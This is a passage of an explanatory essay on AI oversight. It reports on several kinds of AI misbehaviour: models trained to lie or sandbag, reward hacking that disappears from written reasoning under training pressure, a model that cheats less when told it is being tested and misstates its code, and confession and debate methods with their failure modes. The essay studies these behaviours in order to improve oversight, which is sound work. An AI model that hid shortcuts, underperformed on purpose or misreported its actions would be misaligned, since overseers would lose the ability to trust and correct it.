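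A false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, and that belief is difficult to establish. A model trained to call the sky green might be lying, but it might also have come to believe the sky is green, or have learned the words as a reflex. In the last two cases, a detector that finds no lie is right, but its answer would count as an error in the test. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of publicly available models trained to have hidden behaviour, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Both the good and the bad results of earlier tests are therefore hard to interpret.

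The researchers trained 13 models from two versions of Qwen, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). One of the 13 treats the user as a woman. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model's written reasoning mentions that the user is female, and it chooses the feminine forms. When the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, its reasoning again states that the user is female and adds that it should deny this, and it answers that it has no information. Another model deliberately does badly on mathematics questions, but only when they are in English.

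To check that the beliefs were real, Cooney and colleagues first kept only training examples whose reasoning showed clear signs of the belief. But a model can learn to write such reasoning without it affecting anything else, so they also gave some of the models new tasks in which the belief would be useful but nobody asked about it. The gender models acted on their belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new questions. Even a model that firmly held the belief might not reach 100%, because it can often answer such questions without using the belief.

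They then tried four detectors:

- A chain-of-thought judge, here the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's written reasoning and its answer and rates how likely it is that the model lied.
- The Apollo probe reads the model's activations during the answer.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the moment when the model says yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?"
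- The Unrelated Questions detector asks 50 irrelevant yes-or-no questions after the answer, and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no.

For comparison, the researchers also tested lies induced by the prompt. They picked trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then told or pressured it to give a false answer. Across 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, which is good news if it holds for other kinds of lie.

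The detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse on the models trained to lie. The scores below are median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it labels honest, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Lies from a prompt | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
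| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie. But the researchers had trained these models on examples selected because the reasoning revealed the model's belief, which gave the judge an advantage.

To find out why the results did not carry over, Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models with the instructions behind the gender models, without any extra training. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions still scored near chance, so they seem unable to detect this style of lie whether it comes from prompting or training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that training caused its lower score on the trained ones.

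Some of the Apollo probe's trouble also seems to come from its threshold. On the trained liars, it scored a lie higher than an honest answer about 75% of the time, well above chance. But the researchers had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and at that setting the probe separated these lies from honest answers hardly better than guessing. An owner with an unfamiliar model and no confirmed lies would not know where to move the threshold. A threshold problem also affected an earlier study, which had reported that such a probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that the figure fell to 73.2% after they corrected a discrepancy in the threshold code.

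They also point out that testing a lie detector is circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers need evidence of what it believes, and getting that evidence is itself a kind of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that they can expose in some other way. This rules out testing on a model that conceals a belief from every available method, which is the case ELK most needs to cover.

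Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be one useful tool among many for auditing a model. They consider current detectors far from being able to support a statement like "this model does not believe it has such a goal, with at least 95% probability". People in the hypothetical world would have roughly this kind of assurance. Even a perfect lie detector would miss a goal that the model does not know it has.

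### Reasoning that stops mentioning shortcuts

The chain-of-thought judge works only while models write down what they are doing, and training can change that. Developers often reward a model for passing a test, and the model may find a shortcut that passes without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. If the reward also depends on the model's reasoning, training may penalize open discussion of a shortcut more reliably than the shortcut itself.

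Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an example Google found in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google used the run to estimate the effect of putting direct training pressure on the model's written reasoning.

During the run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

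Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. Google could tell it wasn't because the solutions showed signs of hacking. Neither percentage would include a shortcut that left no sign in the reasoning or the solution.

The model did not lie by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning, since nobody had asked about them, but such omissions remove evidence that people could have used to catch a lie. Models may also become better at controlling what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all other current models on a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark did not exist yet.

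### Asking for a confession

If pressure on a model's reasoning teaches it to reveal less, developers could try rewarding it for disclosure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such an experiment, the closest test so far of whether a model will report basic facts about its own actions.

After the model answers a user, a system message prompts it to write a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any doubts or difficult judgement calls. A separate AI judge scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model can be rewarded for admitting that it cheated without losing any reward it got by cheating.

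OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks that were designed to provoke misbehaviour and differed from the training tasks. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The share of violations it failed to confess could be higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in half of all cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

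Most missed confessions came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. If OpenAI classified these cases correctly, most of the remaining errors are failures of knowledge. Confessions also worked when the model gave its original answer without written reasoning, so they may still work if models stop writing out their reasoning, which would disable the chain-of-thought judge.

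Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might confess to a judge that it could fool. Suppose that a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance. Training on the task will favour the trick. When the confession comes, denying the trick might again fool the judge 50% of the time. But admitting it is easy, because the model can simply point to the trick in the code. Honesty earns more on average as long as

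chance that the judge accepts a true confession > chance that the judge accepts a false denial.

OpenAI trained a model using a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever the real count was, and the judge accepted these labels. Verdicts from a stronger evaluator, used as ground truth, showed that the answers got worse as the weak judge's scores for them rose. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

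The judge doesn't need to know in advance whether the model broke an instruction, which makes the result more relevant to ELK than training on known answers would be. However, the judge still has to recognise a good confession, and in the letter example anyone can confirm the confession by counting words.

The follow-up also shows how hard it is to get a model to report its motives. Training made the model more likely to admit most kinds of bad behaviour, but it appeared to become less likely to admit sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, on a test. In that test, the model is warned that developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. In most of the cases counted as failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, and they would be borderline for narrow elicitation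 too.

Confessions were often less useful than written reasoning for determining whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. Confessions also follow a fixed form, and Barak and colleagues note that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked without mentioning a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

### When a clean report is as hard to check as the work

A reader commenting on Barak and colleagues' post argued that confessions will stop working in exactly the cases ELK is about. An admission of guilt is easy to check because the model can show what it did wrong, but checking a claim that everything is fine is as hard as checking the original work. A model could therefore do something people would not notice and then answer as a human simulator would.

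Whether a model still scores higher by being honest depends on how well the judge understands the problem. The reader imagined subtle tampering that the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding if the model explains it. If the judge marks down a confession it doesn't understand, the model scores higher by admitting a few small faults and leaving out the tampering. This reverses Barak and colleagues' inequality, even though the judge is more likely to accept the explanation than to misunderstand it.

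This is a serious problem in the hypothetical world, where some explanations are too hard for any judge to understand. But the model might not need to explain everything. It could report only the basic fact that the camera no longer shows the room, and the judge could reward this without following the method. The judge would still need some way to confirm the fact, at least in training.

OpenAI's team replied that it was exploring judges with more computing time than the model they assess, and heavy penalties for failing to report any tampering. It also argued that confessing may be safer for a model that isn't certain what it can get away with. Another participant suggested planting subtle opportunities to cheat, much as the trusted operator invents tricks in the vault, so that developers know what an honest confession would contain. The first reader thought this might work for AIs of roughly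 human ability, but worried that a competent schemer could recognise the planted opportunities.

Recent models give some reason to worry about this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a few days of tentative experiments on Claude Fable 5.2. In one environment that tempts models to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of attempts. When told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. Being told this lowered its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%.

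On a wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 seemed almost never to cheat in most environments. In the few cases that the graders flagged, peralice found that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and that the differences mattered. These cases looked like false alarms at first because the model's account was so reasonable. The post calls these misstatements lying. The mismatch doesn't show what the model believed, so it could be a mistake, but either way the report was wrong about a simple fact.

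Here anyone could check the model's report against the code. If a model reports more honestly when it thinks someone might check, its record will be better on questions that people can check than on other questions.

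## Why long arguments are hard to oversee

Anyone can check a model's report against its code, but a plan can be hard to judge even when the model is honest about every fact in it. The SmartVault's AI might truthfully say that its new plan leaves the cameras alone and that it expects the diamond to be on the pedestal tomorrow. The owner might also want to know whether the AI is right to expect this, what the plan assumes about thieves, and whether it is worth the cost. The answers depend on the AI's reasons, which nobody in the hypothetical world can follow once they become complicated.

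Some arguments have far too many steps for a person to check, though a person could follow each one. Others rest on concepts that don't break down into steps a person could follow. Researchers designed debate and amplification for the first kind of argument, and the methods have problems even with those.

### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with an AI that writes a large change to a piece of software, too complex for a person to review in full during training. A second AI acts as the critic, and the debate might go like this:

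1. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function through, step by step, and defends the value.
3. The critic picks one step of the trace, where the code calls a library, and says the library doesn't behave that way.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

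A human judge can now look up the version number and reward whichever debater was right. The judge has settled a dispute about the whole program without reading it. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that every answer people rely on will trace back to something a human fully understood.

Amplification breaks up a problem in a similar way to debate but has no opponents. Beth Barnes explained the difference on the podcast AXRP (2021) with the example of choosing a travel destination. In amplification, a model learns to imitate a person doing small parts of the task. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working as a team, and so on, until one model can do the work of an enormous team. In debate, two models would each propose a destination and criticise the other's proposal.

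### Why a weak judge might be enough

The case for debate began with a result about games. Suppose a game lasts 40 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each turn. There are roughly 10⁵⁹ possible games, so nobody could read them all to find out whether the first player can force a win. But if both players are perfect, a spectator can find out by watching one game, because the first player will win it if a forced win exists and lose it otherwise.

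A debate works the same way, with arguments as moves. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, write the condition for y to be the right answer to a question x as

there is a p₁ such that, for every r₁, there is a p₂ such that, for every r₂, … v(x, p₁, r₁, p₂, r₂, …) = y.

Here the p's are the arguments of the debater proposing y, the r's are the opponent's replies, and v is the judge's verdict on the finished transcript. The debater who is right about y can always win. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, a polynomial-time judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, however long they would take to solve directly.

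Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, which extended this to a still larger class, NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to, so it can't tailor its answer to that part. A liar must either commit to every detail in advance or risk contradicting the copy.

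These results suggested that people could supervise any conclusion backed by a human-readable argument, however long. Both results, though, assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real debaters to have that, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a capable model would use its own shortcuts to find the weak point in a bad argument.

### A hundred steps and one mistake

Researchers tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions about things like floating icebergs and a ball on a string. Debaters defending a wrong answer could often build an argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate.

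Suppose the vault's AI defends a plan with an argument of 100 steps, each of which has to be right. Exactly one step is wrong, nobody knows which, and the judge has time to check only one. A random check finds the mistake 1 time in 100. The other 99 times, the judge sees a correct step, as they would if the whole argument were sound. If the judge initially put the chance of a flaw at 50%, seeing one correct step lowers it only to about 49.7%. Even after checking 50 different steps, the judge would still have missed the mistake half the time.

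The critic is in a similar position. It may have strong independent reasons to think the plan will fail, but all it can say about the argument is that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Asking the argument's author where the mistake is wouldn't help, even if it answered honestly, because it doesn't know either. Cross-examining a saved copy of the author wouldn't help for the same reason.

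Long arguments are also risky when everybody is honest. If 100 independent steps are each 99% likely to be right, the chance that none is wrong is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To be 90% sure that every step in a 100-step argument is right, the judge would need about 99.9% confidence in each one. Barnes and Christiano ran into this difficulty when they mapped out honest arguments. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to expect.

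Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, an enormous number that is hard to factor. The honest debater says that it has prime factors because a reliable test shows that it is not prime. She also offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and says that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would need to know something about the factors to say which. Splitting the range again repeats the problem on a smaller scale. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, since a judge might learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof about a test, and so distrust arguments like the dishonest debater's.

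The physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. A dishonest debater could build them with a fairly general recipe:

1. Choose a smaller claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that it would really support your answer.
3. Argue that the claim is true and that your answer follows from it, then defend the smaller claim in the same way.

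After enough repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected many false claims to build on, and can follow the recipe without knowing which.

A judge who distrusts every long argument that breaks if one step fails would also distrust some honest arguments. The judge also can't require debaters to give the reasons that actually convinced them. An experienced engineer may be justified in feeling 90% sure that a bridge is safe, based on concepts and instincts from years of work, but be unable to write out a 90% convincing case in steps that a layperson could check. The explicit argument would have a different structure from the engineer's own thinking, so the engineer's instincts would be little help in finding a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano think experts are entitled to their confidence much more often than they can justify it to a layperson.

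Limiting the debaters themselves to polynomial time sharply reduces the set of conclusions a judge can trust, leaving only those in a complexity class called MA. These are, roughly, the conclusions with a short proof that a fast computer can check using random numbers.

People can check some long arguments by sampling them at random. Suppose a conclusion rests on 100 separate pieces of evidence and fails only if at least 30 are bad. If 30 are bad, ten random checks will find at least one of them about 97% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust arguments that are either small enough to search or robust enough to fail only if they contain many mistakes. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

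### Estimating where the mistake might be

One response is to stop requiring the critic to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doing this in 2024 by making the debaters write out the full argument, but that gives up the advantage of zooming in on one small part. Their newer design, prover-estimator debate, keeps that advantage and changes the critic's job.

The prover states an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The estimator only has to assign each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim, marks its probability as too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. This continues until the claims are small enough for a human to judge.

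Between those two ends, the scoring depends on whether the estimator is consistent. Suppose that it gave a subclaim a probability of 0.7, and that its estimates for the next level down imply 0.9. A prover who said "too low" gains the difference. The payment in round k is

rᵏ × s × (result − p),

where p is the earlier estimate and s is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The organisers draw answers to the new subclaims at random, using the estimator's probabilities. The result is 1 if those answers support the claim in dispute and 0 if they don't. In the final round, a person's judgement replaces the random draw. The number r is less than 1 and k counts down to zero, so later rounds are worth more, and an estimator that lies early on loses more when it is eventually caught than it gained.

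For the argument with one mistake in 100 steps, the estimator can rate the conclusion almost certainly false and each step 99% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent as long as it also predicts that exactly one step is wrong. Whichever step the prover picks is probably correct, so the 99% estimate is off by only one percentage point. The prover gains almost nothing, and the estimator wins without finding the mistake. If the prover hides a mistake inside that step in the same way, the error shrinks to about one in 10,000.

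But an estimator could also attack a good argument this way, by putting slightly low probabilities on many subclaims. The design therefore works only for arguments that can tolerate small doubts, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong,

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

Their example is a drug that two-thirds of studies support. If there are 600 studies, 400 favour the drug, and 100 of those would have to be flawed to eliminate the majority. If exactly 100 of the 400 are flawed, and any 100 are equally likely to be the flawed ones, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is sure to change, so ρ is 4. In the argument with 100 steps that must all be right, a 1 in 100 chance of error in each step can guarantee a false conclusion, so ρ is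 100.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, can expect a payoff of at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

against any estimator. And for any prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff down to

(share of answers that are correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that can be made smaller by giving the estimator more computation. Lying therefore pays less than telling the truth. Stability matters only for the honest prover's guarantee. If an argument is unstable, the prover loses even when it is right, so the method rejects some good arguments but doesn't reward bad ones.

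Stability also reduces the number of attempts needed in training. If claims split into ten subclaims at each of three levels, an ordinary debate that picks subclaims at random would need about 1,000 attempts to find a single hidden mistake. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρᵈ attempts, where d is the number of levels, which is 64 if ρ is 4.

This is a substantial theoretical advance, but the guarantee has many conditions. The estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the effort is "comparable" only when q is small. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one. Its construction repeatedly corrects the estimator against the true answers, which nobody has, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this procedure cannot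 be run. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces an equally good estimator. Even then, the result holds on average over many questions and doesn't guarantee the verdict in any one debate.

The most important condition in the hypothetical world is that the prover must know the right answer to every subclaim, down to claims that a person can judge. Irving points out that stability would mean almost nothing without this condition. Someone could restate nearly any problem in an algebraic form that spreads the evidence over a great many claims, and the argument would then be stable, but no debater could answer the claims. So prover-estimator debate might preserve a good part of scalable oversight if a model's reasons can be broken into pieces small enough for a person to judge and don't depend delicately on any one piece. If the reasons rely on concepts that people lack,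 there may be no such pieces for the judge to examine.

### Facts that no argument contains

Barnes and Christiano distinguish between knowledge from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge from generalising over a lot of data. Debate is designed to verify the first kind. Lechner and colleagues argue that debate theorists have focused too much on computation, when an AI's main advantage over people is likely to be what it has learned about the universe. They think even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest standard problems. AlphaFold seems to do so for proteins, but it has probably learned something about the proteins that nature produces.

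If they are right, it is misleading to picture a judge following a clever proof. A model might have learned from the records of millions of locks that a certain kind fails in damp weather. There may be no deduction to check, and a judge who asked for the next step would get only another statistical pattern.

Lechner and colleagues also object that a winning strategy is useless if training never finds it. In their model, the debaters propose an answer to each question in a series and argue about it, then the judge gives a verdict. The debaters begin with only a list of ways the judge might decide, and nobody tells them the true answers. Lechner and colleagues measure success by how many wrong answers the debaters propose.

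They prove that on some problems, debaters who try to defeat each other never learn, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperation helps because the two can choose arguments to find out how the judge decides. This doesn't mean that developers should replace opponents with partners, because the cooperating debaters share the goal of giving true answers, and much of the purpose of oversight is to get an AI to have that goal.

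Their result about human error is more worrying. For some problems, debaters would make only d mistakes with a perfect judge, but must make a number proportional to d × k if the judge gets k debates wrong. Suppose d is 20 and the judge gets 50 debates out of 10,000 wrong. Ignoring constant factors, the debaters make about 1,000 mistakes, or 10% of their answers, because the judge was wrong 0.5% of the time. A learner shown the answers directly, with 50 of them wrong, would make only about 100 mistakes. Nobody has shown that real debates behave like these worst cases, but people could ignore the possibility only if the final claims in a debate were very easy for the judge.

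### What experiments have found

Most debate experiments have used language models as both debaters and judges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see positive signs in this work because debate sometimes made verdicts on standard datasets more accurate. Their examples include a 2024 study by Kenton and others, in which weaker models judged stronger ones. Irving, who helped invent debate, thinks that experiments since Barnes and Christiano's have lacked the power to detect obfuscated arguments. Success on short questions is therefore weak evidence that debate works for arguments with hundreds of steps.

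Recent attempts to use debate on more realistic work have been less encouraging. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) found that debate was little or no better than a single AI judge at detecting sabotage in AI safety research. Using many agents, each investigating one possible kind of sabotage, did slightly better, but the difference was within the noise.

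Debate and amplification both rely on AI helpers that can judge pieces of work, and researchers can test that ability separately. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models can choose between two proposals for AI safety research. This task has no answer key, so the study compared the models with experienced researchers. An AI model wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

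Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences agreed with those of the other pair of researchers only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Among preferences that researchers held strongly after discussion, agreement was 68%. Some of the improvement comes from dropping the less confident judgements. It can't be just two people persuading each other, because researchers were always compared with the pair that had not been in the same conversation. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

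The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models is very unreliable.

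All of these proposals were short enough to read and used concepts people understand, but experts who had read them barely agreed until they had talked. Part of the difficulty of judging work is therefore predicting what will matter, which checking individual steps can't settle. The test also measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong, so a model with better taste than theirs would lose points for it. But there is no sign of that yet, and a developer who used AI to judge safety research today would be relying on judges that do little better than chance.

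### When a program can check every step

A formal proof is one kind of argument that people can trust completely without following it. Every step has to obey fixed rules, and a program such as Lean can check all the steps rather than a sample, even if there are a million. If any step is wrong, Lean rejects the proof.

People need this help even with arguments of ordinary length. The prover-estimator paper is about arguments with mistakes that are hard to find, and the main theorem in its first version contained a mistake. That version defined stability using each subclaim's probability given the others, when it should have used the probability of each subclaim taken separately. Three further authors found and fixed the error, and the acknowledgements credit the proof assistant Lean with exposing gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

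On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many results about which problems are hard. The hypothesis was, roughly, that any method for solving a standard type of logic puzzle must take exponentially longer as the puzzles grow. The model found a method that doesn't, and OpenAI published the paper along with a proof that Lean had checked. Someone who trusts Lean can therefore accept the result without following the argument.

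People still have to understand what the program has checked. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about the formal statement. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked the statement and confirmed that it expresses the intended result, for a bound slightly weaker than the one in the paper but still enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider also worked out, though the paper doesn't mention it, that the new method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, far more than would fit in the memory of any computer. So someone who relied only on the proof would know that a faster method exists, but might wrongly expect it to be useful.

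Most plans have no statement like this to check. To prove that a vault keeps thieves out, someone would have to define "thief" and "out" mathematically and write down everything relevant about locks, cameras and thieves as assumptions. Lean could confirm that safety follows from the assumptions, but it couldn't check whether a particular camera has a loose wire. A plan for an economy would be even harder to formalize, because people disagree about what would count as success.

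Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and prover-estimator debate for the rest. The two methods complement each other well. Mathematical proofs are unstable, since a single bad step can ruin them, but a program can check every step. Conclusions from many studies or witnesses can't be formalised, but they usually survive a few mistakes. Neither method covers an argument that depends on every step when none of the steps can be formalised. The SmartVault's strangest plans could easily be like this, with thousands of movements that each have to happen at the right moment, in a building that nobody has fully described.

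### Irving and Yudkowsky

Well-informed people disagree about how much this gap matters. In August 2026, at the ILIAD III conference, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by taking turns stating a belief while the other raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, was more or less beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

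Irving, now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, has spent years on the methods that would have to work. The prover-estimator paper still calls for protocols that can cope with systematic human mistakes and with debaters who hide information in the wording of their subclaims, and it says the wider safety argument has many other gaps. The paper's theorems show that some kinds of debate can withstand obfuscated arguments, which is a reason to think the problem is less hopeless than it looked in 2020. They don't show that the arguments behind powerful AI systems' plans will be stable, and no experiments have yet tested this.

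People who think the problem is solvable may still doubt that there is plenty of time to solve it. When an interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization with a podcast, asked Irving when would be the right time to slow down AI development, he answered "Now" and added that a careful analysis would probably put the date some way in the past.

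## What people could decide with honest facts but no explanations

If AI development doesn't slow down in time, people may have to act on plans whose reasons they can't understand, even with the help of debate. In the hypothetical world, they would still have honest answers about basic facts, which are enough for many decisions.

### Rejecting a plan without understanding it

The SmartVault's owner can reject any plan that ends with the diamond gone, the camera showing a false picture or a guard dead, no matter how the plan causes it. A plan can then no longer succeed by faking the video, at least when the predictor's latent knowledge includes the tampering, so the owner can keep using a powerful search.

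The same kind of veto works for much larger projects. Christiano and colleagues imagine AIs building a complicated factory in Tanzania that might be making tiny drones to kill everyone. People who could ask what the factory makes and whether anyone will die because of it, and get honest answers, would be far better off than people who had to guess, even if they never learned how its machines worked.

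The value of a veto depends on what happens if the owner rejects every plan. The owner loses nothing if no thief is coming, but could lose the diamond if one is at the door. Approving a plan is also harder than rejecting it. One bad answer is enough to reject a plan, but however many good answers the owner gets, the plan may still do harm in a way they haven't asked about.

### Why keeping people safe might be enough

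Christiano and colleagues compare a good future to the diamond. The owner can keep the diamond safe tonight without deciding what to do with it. Similarly, people can keep themselves safe now and let their future selves, who will have had longer to think, decide what they ultimately want.

On this view, the AI doesn't have to get borderline cases right, as long as people ask about the events that lead up to them. If the world is going well, nobody will doubt that the people in it are alive and healthy, so by the time it is unclear whether the figures on screen count as living people, something has already gone wrong.

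People need more than safety, since a person locked in a comfortable prison cell can be alive and healthy. They also need to keep their options open, which in a competitive world requires somebody to acquire money, resources and influence on their behalf. An AI could do this through plans that nobody understands. But it is hard to specify what the AI should aim for without asking it which futures are good, and that is not a question about a basic fact.

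### A chain of delegates

An appendix to ARC's 2021 report suggests replacing that question with a long series of smaller ones about whom to trust. This is a form of indirect normativity, which means defining an AI's goal by what suitable people would eventually conclude instead of writing the goal down. Christiano and colleagues offer it as a rough illustration of why narrow answers may be enough. In a simple world without chance events, it would work like this:

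1. The AI considers many possible worlds, which follow from different actions it could take. Most of them contain people to whom the owner could hand over decisions, such as the owner as they will be tomorrow.
2. The owner compares these people by asking what has happened to them. For example, tomorrow's owner might have eaten dinner if the AI locks the door, and have missed a meal if it doesn't.
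3. The owner picks the person whose decisions they would trust most. This will usually be a near-future version of themselves, but it could be someone wiser, especially if the owner is about to die.
4. That person picks the next delegate in the same way, and so on for a long time. Most of these people don't exist yet, so the AI predicts what each of them would say.
5. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

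Each person in the chain only has to judge the near future. A person in 2026 may have no idea whether 2040 is going well, but someone in 2039 could probably tell, and someone in 2038 could tell whether the person in 2039 had been safe and free to think. Each judgement is about as hard as deciding what to do tomorrow, and it doesn't get harder as the AI becomes more capable. The proposal therefore suits the hypothetical world, because the delegates mostly need facts about people's lives.

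The chain could even catch some harms that people can't see today. Suppose a plan would slowly contaminate the water supply. Tomorrow's owner would feel fine, but people twenty years later would be ill and know why. If the AI predicts this, their anger counts against the plan now.

The proposal rests on four stated assumptions:

- It is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and preserve options.
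- People accept a future in which AIs mostly wait for them to work out what is good. Until then, the AIs do only the basics, as judged by present moral views, and this doesn't stop them acquiring resources.
- The AI can reason about what people want, and about what future people will say, at least as well as the report itself does.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable and can reason about their own situation to the same standard.

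The first assumption is probably the most important. If an AI could compete only by neglecting people's safety, the AIs that neglected it would win. The assumption about prediction is weaker than it sounds. The AI only has to know that distant delegates won't want to be powerless, and gather influence they can use once they have decided what they want. It doesn't have to predict their wishes in any detail. Christiano and colleagues argue that an unaligned AI seeking long-term power would face much the same planning problem, so an equally capable AI working for people should be able to solve it too.

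Small errors could still add up. Suppose, to invent a number, that each daily handover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing control to someone with slightly worse judgement, and that nobody ever corrects the mistake. The chance that this happens at least once in ten years is

1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.31.

Christiano and colleagues accept this risk. They reply that people already face it without AI, because the choices people make today affect who they will be when they choose tomorrow. That seems fair for ordinary mistakes, but it is less reassuring if somebody is causing the mistakes on purpose.

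### The ten-second advertisement

In one of the appendix's examples, a brilliant marketer wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, and carefully chooses a ten-second advertisement to show you. Five years later you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote yourself to making them. Nothing looks wrong along the way. You eat well and think things over calmly, so each delegate in the chain is happy to trust the next. The last delegate wants paperclips, so the AI concludes that it should help make them.

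Honest answers about basic facts don't expose this manipulation. You have no theory of how ten seconds of video could change your values years later, so a narrow reporter may attribute the change to chance.

Asking the AI whether you have been influenced in a way you would object to would require ambitious elicitation. Christiano and colleagues instead make use of the fact that successful manipulation is rare unless somebody arranges it. Before you saw the advertisement, you could have seen many others, and you had no reason to prefer one over another. Suppose there were 1,000, and 999 of them would have left you with no interest in paperclips. The AI could then judge a future full of paperclips by

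the average verdict across all the futures that looked equally good to you in advance.

One enthusiast among a thousand hardly affects the average, so the AI has little reason to make paperclips. If the method worked, it would protect you from a plan that nobody could explain to you. You wouldn't have to know how the advertisement works, or even that anybody tried to manipulate you.

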